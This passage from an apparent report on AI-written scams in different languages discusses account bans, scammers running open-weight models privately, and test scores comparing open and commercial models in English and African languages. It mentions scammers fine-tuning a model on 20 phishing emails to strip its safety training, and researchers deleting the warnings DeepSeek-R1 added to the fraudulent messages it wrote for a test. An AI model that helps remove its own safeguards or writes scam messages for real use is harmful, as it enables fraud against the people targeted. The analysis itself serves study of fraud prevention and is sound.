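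The networks that OpenAI and Anthropic have banned show that account monitoring can catch fraud that no single request reveals, which supports the ordinary-request view. But neither company has published how many scams it misses in each language, so we cannot tell whether monitoring works more evenly across languages than refusals do.

### Models on a scammer's own machine

A ban works only if the scammer needs the company's service. If a scammer runs an open-weight model at home or in a scam compound, the model's developer cannot see the requests and has no account to close. The model keeps its safety training at first, but the scammer can train it further, as Meléndez and colleagues did with only 20 real phishing emails.

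DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the fraudulent messages for Yang and colleagues' test, is also an open-weight model. The researchers used it through an online service and had to delete warnings that it sometimes added. Most of its messages in both Chinese and English were good enough for the test, and the researchers discarded only about 7% as ambiguous or otherwise unsuitable. A scammer who lost access to ChatGPT in either language would therefore have an alternative.

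A scammer who runs a model privately still needs phone numbers or messaging accounts to reach people, and somewhere to receive their money. Phone companies, messaging apps and banks can act on those regardless of which model wrote the text.

Open-weight models are a poorer substitute for commercial models in some languages than in others. In Azime and colleagues' test, the best open-weight model scored 74.8 for language quality in English, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 99.0. In the African languages, the best open-weight score was 46.8 and Luna's was 86.2. A scammer whom Luna refused would therefore lose more quality by switching to an open-weight model in isiZulu or Twi than in English. The test did not include the largest open-weight models, which may write these languages better. Unless they do, refusals and bans by leading commercial companies may prevent more fraud in low-resource languages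 than in English, as long as the scammer's request gives the company some reason to act.
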